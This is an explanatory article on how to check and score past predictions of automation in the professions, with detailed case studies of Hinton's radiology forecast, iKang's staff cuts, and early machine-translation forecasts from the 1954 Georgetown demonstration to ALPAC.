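# How accurate past predictions of automation in law, accounting, radiology and translation turned out to be

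## What was predicted and how a prediction of adoption can be checked

Since the 1950s, experts, consultants and statistical agencies have predicted when software would take over work in law, accounting, radiology and translation, and how many jobs would be lost as a result. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, but comparing the predictions with what happened is hard. Forecasters meant several different things by "automation", and few wrote their predictions in a form that a later reader could mark right or wrong.

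### The professions and the software

Lawyers advise clients, research the law, draft documents and argue cases. They held about 864,800 jobs in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Lawyers*. Accountants prepare financial records and auditors examine them. The bureau counts the two together, at about 1.6 million jobs, in *Accountants and Auditors*. Translators carry written text from one language into another, and interpreters do the same for speech. The bureau also combines these two, at 73,900 jobs in 2025, in *Interpreters and Translators*. Radiologists are physicians who read X-rays and other medical images and report what they find.

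An expert system is a program that applies rules its builders collected from human specialists. Expert systems were the leading commercial AI of the 1980s. Machine translation is the use of software to translate text. A human translator often corrects the software's draft, a step called post-editing.

Technology-assisted review is used in lawsuits for e-discovery, in which each side must find and hand over relevant electronic documents. A person labels a small subset of the documents as relevant or not, and the software uses those labels to classify the rest or rank them by how likely they are to be relevant (Grossman and Cormack, 2018, *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*). Vendors sell the machine-learning version as "predictive coding".

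Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image for a radiologist to examine. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, distinguishes it from computer-aided diagnosis, which also estimates, for example, how likely a marked spot is to be malignant. Generative AI, the newest of these technologies, is software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. People in all four professions can use it for many tasks that once needed a specialized program.

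### Five claims that go by one name

A forecaster who expects software to "take over" a profession's work may be making any of five claims. An invented case shows how far apart they can lie. In 2015 a consultant studies a country with 10,000 junior lawyers, who spend much of their time checking commercial leases for faulty clauses. She predicts that by 2025 software will check leases as well as the juniors do, and that a third of their jobs will be gone. In 2025 things stand like this:

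| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Invented outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the machine can do the task | A test on the same leases | Software finds 95% of faulty clauses, junior lawyers 90% |
| Availability: a product is on sale | Vendors' price lists | Three vendors sell one |
| Purchase: firms buy it | Sales records or a survey of firms | 60% of firms hold a license |
| Adoption: professionals use it routinely in paid work | Usage logs or a survey of lawyers | 15% of junior lawyers use it every week |
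| Displacement: fewer people have jobs, or they work fewer hours, because of it | Employment records, plus a reason to blame the software | 10,400 junior lawyers, a rise of 4% |

The consultant was right about what the technology could do but badly wrong about the jobs it would displace. When checking a lease costs less, landlords pay to check leases they used to sign unread, and a lawyer still has to answer for the result. The prediction's accuracy therefore depends on whether we judge it by the test or by the payroll.

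Displacement is also hard to check because employment records give only the total number of jobs. If the country would have had 11,000 junior lawyers without the software, then the software removed 600 jobs even though the profession grew. Records can refute a prediction that employment will fall by a third, but checking a prediction that software will eliminate jobs requires an estimate of what would have happened without the software, and that estimate can always be disputed.

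*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the invention of a method, its development into products, a person's or firm's decision to adopt it, and the slow diffusion of its use through society. It cites a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, though most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. A forecast of "40% adoption by 2024" would therefore have been right if adoption meant any use, but far too high if it meant the share of work hours. Both figures are more than two years old and have presumably risen.

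Results from capability tests can also be mistaken for predictions of adoption. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam relies on recall of legal knowledge, at which language models excel, and is a poor measure of the ability to draft a filing, which has no single correct answer. Some capability researchers now warn readers about this themselves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, notes that its results concern capabilities and that the cost of fitting a tool into a particular firm could hold adoption back. *Position* (2026) adds that the larger effects may come from reorganized work, with fewer support staff in one place and more checking in another, which task-by-task tests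 will miss.

Technical capability is still of some use as a guide to adoption. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, compared about 888,000 published instruction files for AI agents (programs that carry out a sequence of steps) with nearly 18,000 descriptions of job tasks. The tasks for which people had built agents matched measures of technical capability better than they matched records of everyday chatbot use. This pattern did not hold among occupations that require a master's degree or more, where agent-building fell as pay rose. The researchers conclude that feasibility is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of use. Their data come mostly from technically sophisticated early adopters who share files on the programming site GitHub, so they are weak evidence about law firms or hospitals. But the finding about highly paid, highly educated workers is relevant because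 most of the forecasts about law and radiology concern such workers.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a date, a threshold, a population and a data source. An example is "By the end of 2030, at least half the lawyers in US firms of more than 500 lawyers will use generative AI every week, as measured by a named annual survey," which is also clearly a claim about adoption. A forecast such as "AI will soon transform legal practice" lacks all four elements.

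In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to check. Some were exact enough, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" left unclear how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given the growth of the internet, the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

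Choosing data to check a forecast against can be difficult because sources that seem to measure the same thing may count different groups. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the people who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started at age 15. Legal employment figures also differ in what they cover. FindLaw, a legal information site, reported in 2026 that the American legal services industry had 21,700 more jobs in July than a year earlier, while the number of new law graduates taking jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers had gone down. Both can be true because the first figure covers a whole industry and the second a single class of graduates. The industry total, about 1.25 million, includes paralegals and secretaries but leaves out lawyers who work for governments or in companies' own legal departments.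 According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 51% of lawyers work in legal services.

Adoption is even harder to check in translation. The official US count combines translators with interpreters, so the rise in sign-language interpreting that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects could hide a fall in written translation. The terms for the tools are also ambiguous. The bureau says nearly all translators use software, but that includes databases of earlier translations, which are not machine translation. In law, Grossman and Cormack complain that some vendors apply the term "technology-assisted review" to programs that merely remove duplicate files or group emails into threads. A survey that leaves such terms undefined will overestimate adoption.

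Forecasters who want an unambiguous outcome tend to pick something easy to measure, usually a test. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which its writers defined by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. The question will have a clear answer, but it is about capability and does not forecast what will happen to jobs. Usage data can also be precise, and it measures adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking how many enterprises deploy AI tools, what share of software developers actively use them, and how often they do so for each type of task.

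### How to score a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether adoption reached the predicted threshold by the predicted date. This is crude, since a forecast of 50% adoption counts as a miss whether the true figure was 48% or 3%. It also helps to record the direction of each error. Misses split evenly between too high and too low suggest that the forecasters were guessing, while misses nearly all in the same direction, such as adoption coming later than predicted, suggest a bias that readers can correct for.

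For timing, a useful measure is the ratio of the actual to the predicted waiting time:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{year it happened} - \text{year of the forecast}}{\text{year predicted} - \text{year of the forecast}}$$

The denominator of the ratio is the forecast horizon. If someone predicted in 2000 that most firms would use a tool by 2005, and most firms did not use it until 2015, the ratio is 15/5, or 3, so the wait was three times as long as predicted. A ratio below 1 means that the change came early. If most firms still do not use the tool in 2026, the ratio is at least 26/5, or 5.2, and still rising. Overdue predictions have to stay in the sample, because averaging only those that eventually came true would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. A given delay also raises the ratio more when the horizon is short. A forecast that is two years late has a ratio of 3 if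 its horizon was one year and 1.1 if its horizon was twenty years.

Some forecasters give probabilities, and for these the standard measure is the Brier score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts; Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions its usual modern form is

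$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose four questions ask whether most members of a profession will use a certain tool every week by a given date, and only one comes true. An enthusiast who gave all four a 90% chance has one squared error of 0.01 and three of 0.81, for an average of 0.61. Another forecaster, who gave 60% to the one that came true and 20% to each of the others, has one squared error of 0.16 and three of 0.04, for an average of 0.07. Someone who claimed no knowledge and answered 50% every time would average 0.25, which is much better than the enthusiast.

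Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *p* and writes down *f*, she should expect a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. For example, if she believes the chance is 70%, writing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while writing 100% gives 0.30.

These scores mean little without a comparison, because a person can build a good record by predicting things that nobody doubts. To show skill, a forecaster must beat a naive model, meaning a simple rule such as "shares stay as they are". In Brier's own paper, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, better than the 0.42 for a rule that always gave a 30% chance of rain, even though 30% was the actual frequency of rain.

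Most old forecasts about the professions contain no probabilities, which rules out the Brier score and makes simpler scores harder to interpret. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence and poorly if she claimed 90%. If she said only "likely" or "possibly", readers can't tell how well she did.

### Forecasts not yet due, and failures that everyone remembers

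The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that American interpreters and translators will hold 75,400 jobs in 2035, 2% more than in 2025. Nobody can check this projection until there is a count for 2035, though people who have watched machine translation improve may be right to doubt it. The agency does not regard such numbers as forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026), it describes them as what would happen under stated assumptions. One of these is that technology will progress about as it has in the past, which the agency concedes might not hold for AI. Readers can still compare the projection with the outcome, and a large miss would be evidence that this assumption failed.

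A group of forecasts with the same deadline can't be scored reliably until that deadline passes. Suppose twenty forecasts all say "by 2030" and six have come true by 2026. Counting all twenty gives a success rate of 30%, which is too low if any others come true in the next four years. Leaving out the fourteen open cases gives 100%, which is misleading because a forecast like this can come true before its deadline but can rarely fail before it. Careful research has also had this problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for political and economic forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser found that the "long-term" accuracy in Tetlock's book refers mostly to horizons of three to five years.

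Judging forecasts from memory causes a different error, because dramatic predictions are remembered more often than modest ones. Many people have heard that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that software would soon outperform radiologists. Few people would retell an accurate projection that the number of accounting jobs would grow by a few percent. If forecasters made 200 predictions about the professions and 80 failed, the failure rate would be 40%. But if ten of the failures and two of the successes became famous, someone who knew only those twelve would put the rate at 83%. Muehlhauser noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples like these, with optimists listing predictions that look prescient and pessimists listing blunders.

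Such lists lack a base rate, which is the share of similar past predictions that came true. To get one, a researcher has to choose which predictions count as similar (the reference class) before looking at the outcomes, and then score all of them, including the unremarkable ones. Several teams have done this for technology forecasts in general, and their success rates are a better guide to how often forecasts come true than any number of anecdotes. The history of a notorious failure can still show which of the five claims the forecaster got wrong, and what kept a profession from using a machine that could do the task.

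## Predictions that software would replace radiologists

Researchers had been trying to make computers read X-rays for half a century when Geoffrey Hinton made his famous remark in 2016. Lee Lusted, an American radiologist, made one of the early proposals, for a scanner joined to a computer that would separate normal chest films from abnormal ones. In 1963 Gwilym Lodwick, a physician in Iowa, published a method for predicting from a chest film whether a patient with lung cancer would be alive a year later. Computers could not yet scan a film and hold the image in memory, so Lodwick judged features such as the sharpness of the tumor's edge by eye and entered his scores into a computer, according to *Fifty years of computer analysis in chest imaging* (van Ginneken, 2017).

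In the 1970s programmers wrote rules for finding the lungs, heart and ribs, and these programs were often as brittle as the expert systems of the time. Later software learned from examples how to weigh features that people had chosen. In deep learning, a network of many layers picks out the features itself. This method took over after 2012, when one such network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published more than 300 papers applying it to medical images, so Hinton, a pioneer of the method, had real progress to support his prediction.

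A product that does what Lusted proposed, with no radiologist involved, won European approval only in 2022, 59 years after Lodwick's paper and even longer after Lusted's proposal. Oxipit announced the approval of its program, ChestLink, on March 29 of that year, according to DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022). ChestLink classifies each chest X-ray as "high-confidence normal" or not, and writes reports without a radiologist only for the normal ones, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*.

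### The forecasts of 2016

In a talk at a machine learning conference in Toronto, transcribed in *Is the Singularity near?*, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. It was "just completely obvious", he said, "that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", because the software would get much more experience. Then he hedged: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

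Retellings often leave out the ten years and change "do better" to "replace", as Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* does. The claim Hinton put a date on was about capability. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates that prediction, which lay within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training, which depended on many other things. The other AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object to either, and Gans admits he found the argument compelling at the time.

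The physicians Obermeyer and Emanuel made a similar forecast in *Predicting the Future* (2016), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", the doctors who examine tissue. They argued that these doctors mostly interpret digital images, which a program can take in directly. They expected machines to become more accurate than humans "soon" and gave the timescale as "years, not decades". They thought software would be slower to improve diagnosis in other fields of medicine, partly because the correct answer is often unclear, whereas in radiology a growth is either malignant or benign.

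The forecast that is easiest to check came from Bradley Erickson, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. In August 2016 he predicted that within ten years computers could be reading most routine images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays (Mitchell, 2016, *Will computers replace radiologists?*). He expected radiologists to spend the time on abnormal findings, procedures and patients. His deadline has passed, and in the United States a physician still reads the routine images. The word "could" lets him argue that he was not wrong, as "much of the work" does for Obermeyer and Emanuel, who can also argue that "not decades" gives them until 2036.

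### Whether AI reads images better

Software did not overtake radiologists within the five years Hinton predicted. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (2023) compared 204 radiologists from 11 countries with eight commercial AI products on the same chest images and mammograms. The radiologists had a 0.96 chance of rating a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, and the software had a 0.87 chance. Guessing would give 0.5. The radiologists found 91% of the abnormal images and the software found 71%, although the researchers judged the software no worse than the radiologists on ordinary chest X-rays.

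Ten years on, whether software can replace radiologists depends on the task. In a study of chest X-ray reports summarized by ReachMD, thoracic radiologists found 88.4% of AI-written reports and 89.2% of radiologist-written reports clinically acceptable. The AI reports caught more of the important abnormalities but raised more false alarms. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed still did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace human ones.

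Radiologists do better than AI models on harder and more varied cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. CRASH Lab, which made the test, later reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's model had reached 57%. The revised test of 2026 has 200 cases and takes account of how confident a model is in its answers. The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Within about a year, the best model's score rose from roughly a third of the radiologists' score to three-quarters, though some of that gain may come from the change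 in cases and scoring.

Much of the most favorable evidence concerns AI and radiologists working together, so it doesn't test Hinton's claim. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI examined each mammogram first. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms. They did less reading because only one radiologist, instead of two, read the mammograms in which the software found nothing suspicious. This supports a narrower claim by Obermeyer and Emanuel, that software could replace the second of two radiologists.

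A higher average score wouldn't prove that software could replace radiologists. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a program that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the program missed, because people and software make different mistakes.

Hinton's prediction about what software would be able to do was wrong after five years. After ten, it is about right for routine chest X-rays but still wrong for difficult cases across radiology.

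### Whether training should have stopped

The advice to stop training radiologists assumed that software would be doing their job by the time new trainees qualified. Even ChestLink leaves every doubtful X-ray to a human. American radiologists train for six or seven years after medical school, as a resident explained in The New Republic in 2024. They spend one year in general medicine, four in a radiology residency and one or two in a fellowship.

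If American programs had followed the advice and admitted nobody from 2017 on, the country would lack roughly three to five years' worth of new radiologists by the end of 2026, depending on how many took fellowships. At the 2025 intake of about 1,200 a year, that is 3,600 to 6,000 people. Even without that loss, the country had about 7,500 open radiology jobs in May 2026.

Some students did avoid radiology. Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology residency places in 2020, and he blames fears like the one Hinton voiced. By 2024 the number of American students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. The resident in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had picked other careers because of the predictions. If such fears did reduce the number of radiologists, the forecast contributed to the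 shortage that now makes it look so wrong.

### Hinton's revisions

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In 2025 he told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). He has also said that he was off by about a factor of three (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*).

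These revisions give somewhat different dates. Tripling the five-year horizon gives 2031. The 2023 revision gives 2033 to 2038, which would make the wait 3.4 to 4.4 times as long as he first predicted.

Hinton gave his fullest account in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026). He remembered predicting that "in about 5 years radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore", which is a claim about adoption and much stronger than what he had said. He gave two reasons for the error. The first was that demand for scans is elastic, so people buy many more when the price falls. The second was that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and spent his days interpreting images. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he no longer claims to know whether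 there will be fewer radiologists.

Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, offers a similar defense. He suspects that, over several decades, medicine will come to need fewer radiologists, or the same number to read far more scans. He may well be right, but a forecast that gives a direction without a date can't be proven wrong, and the timing was what mattered to a student choosing a specialty in 2016. The defense works better for image reading, where the software has kept improving, than for the advice about training.

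### The American record to late 2026

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, as saying that "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened". The main figures support his claim, at least on employment.

| Measure | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | About 10% more than ten years earlier | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
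| Vacancies | 7,469 postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training places | 1,208 in 2025, a record and 4% more than in 2024 | Gans |
| Caseload | Up 25% between 2018 and early 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

Gans gives a lower pay figure, $520,000, which was 48% more than in 2015. The two figures are consistent if his is for the year before.

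The Mayo Clinic has become the standard counterexample to Hinton. Lohr reports that its radiology staff grew by 55% after 2016, to more than 400. But the clinic is unusual. Its staff grew more than five times as fast as the profession, and its radiology department has a 40-person AI team, so the national rise of about 1% a year is better evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects national growth to continue more slowly, with 5% more radiology jobs in 2034 than in 2024, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

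By February 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology. Hinton put the number of cleared systems for reading scans at around a hundred, which suggests that he doesn't follow the field closely. The FDA's counts don't show what share of practices use the products, and accounts from individual hospitals differ widely. Mayo uses more than 250 AI models, most heavily in radiology and cardiology, while the resident who wrote in The New Republic had one rudimentary AI package on his workstation.

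Radiologists mostly use the software to decide which scans to read first, to sharpen images and to help summarize reports. Some also use it for measurement. Theodora Potretzke, a Mayo radiologist, used to estimate the volume of a kidney largely by hand. A program she helped design now does it with a click, saving her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. But she told Lohr that she would not hand over "interpretive conclusions".

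### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Most of the products detect only one condition. Miriam Bredella, a radiologist at New York University, watched a demonstration in which a program found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, because its makers hadn't trained it on that bone. According to Wachter, who tells this story, each such program can cost a hospital tens of thousands of dollars a year, and approval for each additional condition may cost the maker more than $1 million. A radiologist has to look for everything at once, so a hospital that buys a fracture detector still needs a radiologist.

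Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimated how much time each kind of software saves. He assumed that programs that move urgent scans up the queue save 1% of reading time. He assumed that those that mark abnormalities save 5% on X-rays and nothing on other scans, since a radiologist must also check the false alarms. Drafting whole reports would save 20%, and letting software clear normal images alone would remove 40% of X-rays and half of mammograms from radiologists' work. These figures are informed guesses, because Langlotz used his own judgment where he found no published measurements. They explain how radiology could acquire a thousand software products without needing fewer people.

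This obstacle is shrinking. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes software, already in clinical use there, that examines an entire X-ray or CT scan and drafts a report that is 95% complete. Someone at Northwestern said it had doubled their efficiency, but the published evidence Langlotz cites for X-rays shows a 15% gain. A rival commercial product from Aidoc was still investigational in November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

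Radiologists also do more than read scans, though estimates of how much more vary. Gans, following the writer Deena Mousa, puts diagnosis at about a third of their time, with the rest going to supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Langlotz estimates that performing and interpreting imaging studies takes two-thirds. His figure includes hands-on procedures and averages two small observational studies, one of 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals and one of a single trainee specialist. Perfect software would leave most of the job intact if reading takes a third of the day, but a hospital could in principle manage with far fewer radiologists if it takes nearly two-thirds.

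Reading an image often depends on knowledge that isn't in it. Wachter recalls a chest radiologist in the early 1980s who would call the same faint smudge normal in a straight man of 50 and a pneumonia typical of AIDS in a gay man of 26. Such cases lack the clear-cut answers that had led Obermeyer and Emanuel to expect radiology to be automated early.

Liability is a plausible explanation, but there is little data to support it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that nobody knows who would be liable for a diagnosis that software missed. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a flaw in one program could harm far more patients than one careless radiologist could. Neither source estimates how many hospitals this has deterred. The approval of ChestLink shows that European regulators, at least, will accept a report with no human author when the X-ray is clearly normal.

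Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. An American hospital that let software report alone would lose that income, so it has a strong reason to keep a radiologist on every case. But the rule doesn't specify how long the radiologist must spend on each one.

Rising demand has probably done the most to protect jobs so far. Caseloads grew faster than the number of radiologists, and the volume of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in a decade, according to Langlotz. Hinton attributes the increase in scans to AI making them cheaper to read. That can explain only a small part of the increase if Langlotz is right that the detection and triage tools now in use save almost no time. An aging population and wider insurance coverage, which Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentions, are more likely causes.

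Growing demand for scans may not protect radiologists' jobs forever. Langlotz projects that AI will cut the hours radiologists work by 33% in five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, and expects growth in scanning to more than make up for it. A 33% cut would require 49% more scans to keep total hours level. At the growth rate of 2018 to 2025, caseloads would rise by about 17% in five years, and total hours would fall by about a fifth. Even if all imaging grew as fast as CT and MRI have, caseloads would rise by about 40%, which is still too little. If AI cut hours by only 14%, 16% more scans would be enough. Langlotz thinks his estimates are toward the upper end of what will happen, since few hospitals will adopt every tool, so radiologists may well keep their jobs. But that conclusion depends on slow adoption and the present shortage of radiologists, as well as on demand.

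### iKang, where the number of radiologists fell

Something close to Hinton's prediction has happened at one large Chinese company. iKang Healthcare runs more than 150 medical check-up centers and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. It began testing AI as a first reader in 2021 and extended it to every center in 2025. The company cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while the number of images stayed steady, as Gong, Li and Liu (2026) report in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*.

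A typical iKang center used to have two radiologists, who read only the scans taken there. Under the new system, each scan goes to a central server, where AI marks suspicious areas. A radiologist then checks the marks, reads the rest of the scan and makes the final judgment. iKang estimates that this halved reading time. The company moved most of the reading to 16 regional centers, raised the pay of the radiologists it kept, and rewarded or penalized them based on their accuracy.

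Halving the reading time alone would have reduced the number of radiologists needed from 400 to about 200. The reorganization presumably eliminated the other 40 posts by pooling work from quiet and busy branches and keeping the stronger readers. The software also made the pooling possible, since radiologists with spare time could take on scans from other cities.

The evidence comes mainly from the company, and there was no comparison group. Gong and colleagues report fewer missed diagnoses and about half as many complaints, though from a small base. The loss of 240 posts at one firm doesn't mean that China has 240 fewer working radiologists, because hospitals may have hired them. Still, a 60% cut at constant volume is more displacement than anyone has reported from an American hospital, and it happened within Hinton's ten years.

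iKang differed from a hospital like Mayo in several ways. It mostly examines employees whose companies pay for an annual check-up, so its typical scan is a routine check for abnormalities. A general physician, not the radiologist, combines the images with the patient's other results and writes the final report, so the radiologist does little besides read scans. Demand was also less elastic, because a company with 1,000 employees buys 1,000 check-ups and has no reason to buy more when scans are read faster. And iKang owned all its branches, so it could close local reading rooms and keep the savings.

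The radiologists who stayed were generally the more experienced ones. This could cause trouble later, because junior radiologists learn by reading easy scans, which are easy only for someone who has already read thousands of them. The resident in The New Republic gave this reason before the iKang results were known.

A radiologist still does a final read of every scan at iKang, yet the company needed 60% fewer people. The American payment rule also requires a physician's final read, so it would prevent an American check-up chain from eliminating radiologists but would still allow it to do what iKang did.

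## Seventy years of predictions about machine translation

The first famous forecast about machine translation dates from January 1954, so we can compare it with more than seventy years of outcomes, against ten for Hinton's forecast about radiologists. It looked foolish for most of that time, but software now matches or beats human translators on many ordinary texts. The sceptics who argued that this could never happen also made errors.

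### The demonstration of 1954

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Leon Dostert, who directed the language institute at Georgetown University, showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and the machine printed English versions such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." The story made the front page of the *New York Times*. By IBM's count, the machine translated more than sixty sentences, but Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, found only twelve in all the press reports.

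The program had a dictionary of 250 stems and endings and six rules that relied on numbered tags on the dictionary entries. For example, Russian puts the two words for "major general" in the opposite order, so the entry for *gyeneral* carried tag 21 and the entry for *mayor* carried tag 110. When the program reached tag 110, it looked back for tag 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse. Other rules chose between meanings. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program used the ending to choose.

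Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin had picked the sentences. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, and the dictionary contained the words needed to translate them. The machine did apply the rules, but its output was not evidence of how well it would translate text its builders had never seen.

Dostert admitted that nobody could yet "insert a Russian book at one end" and get an English one out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact "in important functional areas of several languages". He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which was 80 times the vocabulary of the demonstration with only 17 times as many rules. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported the same number of rules as his estimate for scientific and technical literature in general. The *Christian Science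 Monitor* went further than Dostert, telling readers to expect machines translating "all languages with equal aplomb" within a few years.

He gave a date but didn't specify what would count as success. "Important functional areas" could mean chemistry abstracts or most of what people write, and a forecast worded as "may well be" is hard to prove wrong.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was the first person hired to work on machine translation, at MIT in 1951. In late 1958, shortly before Dostert's five years ended, he visited nearly all the main American research centers. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that the world had spent about $3 million on the subject in 1958, up from about $10,000 in 1952.

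One Georgetown group claimed that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was close. Bar-Hillel learned that the group had recently demonstrated its program mostly on text it had analyzed beforehand. When the group did only part of this preparation, the output was sometimes ungrammatical. Bar-Hillel offered to find or invent Russian sentences that any such program would turn into gibberish or, worse, into sensible English with the wrong meaning.

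The argument behind this offer appears in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In its example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a child's playpen, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer tell which was meant. Readers choose the playpen without thinking because they already know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen, a fact that isn't in the story.

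Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start the field, thought a program could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. When his colleagues asked why they shouldn't give the machine that knowledge, he called the idea of a machine with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

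That was a fair description of the field in 1960, but Bar-Hillel inferred from the lack of any proposal that there would never be one. He called high-quality automatic translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

He qualified his argument by saying that he had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and he was ready to believe that whole scientific articles might contain none. He also wrote that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never translate well consistently, but his 1960 argument does not rule out consistently good translation by a machine that can learn.

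Bar-Hillel also made a short-range forecast, which was too optimistic. He thought that a machine and a human post-editor could soon produce good translations together on commercial terms if researchers stopped pursuing full automation.

### What ALPAC found

In 1964 the American agencies that paid for most of this research, including the CIA and the Department of Defense, had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) review it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and none was "in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful text in 1962, it had to use post-editing, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

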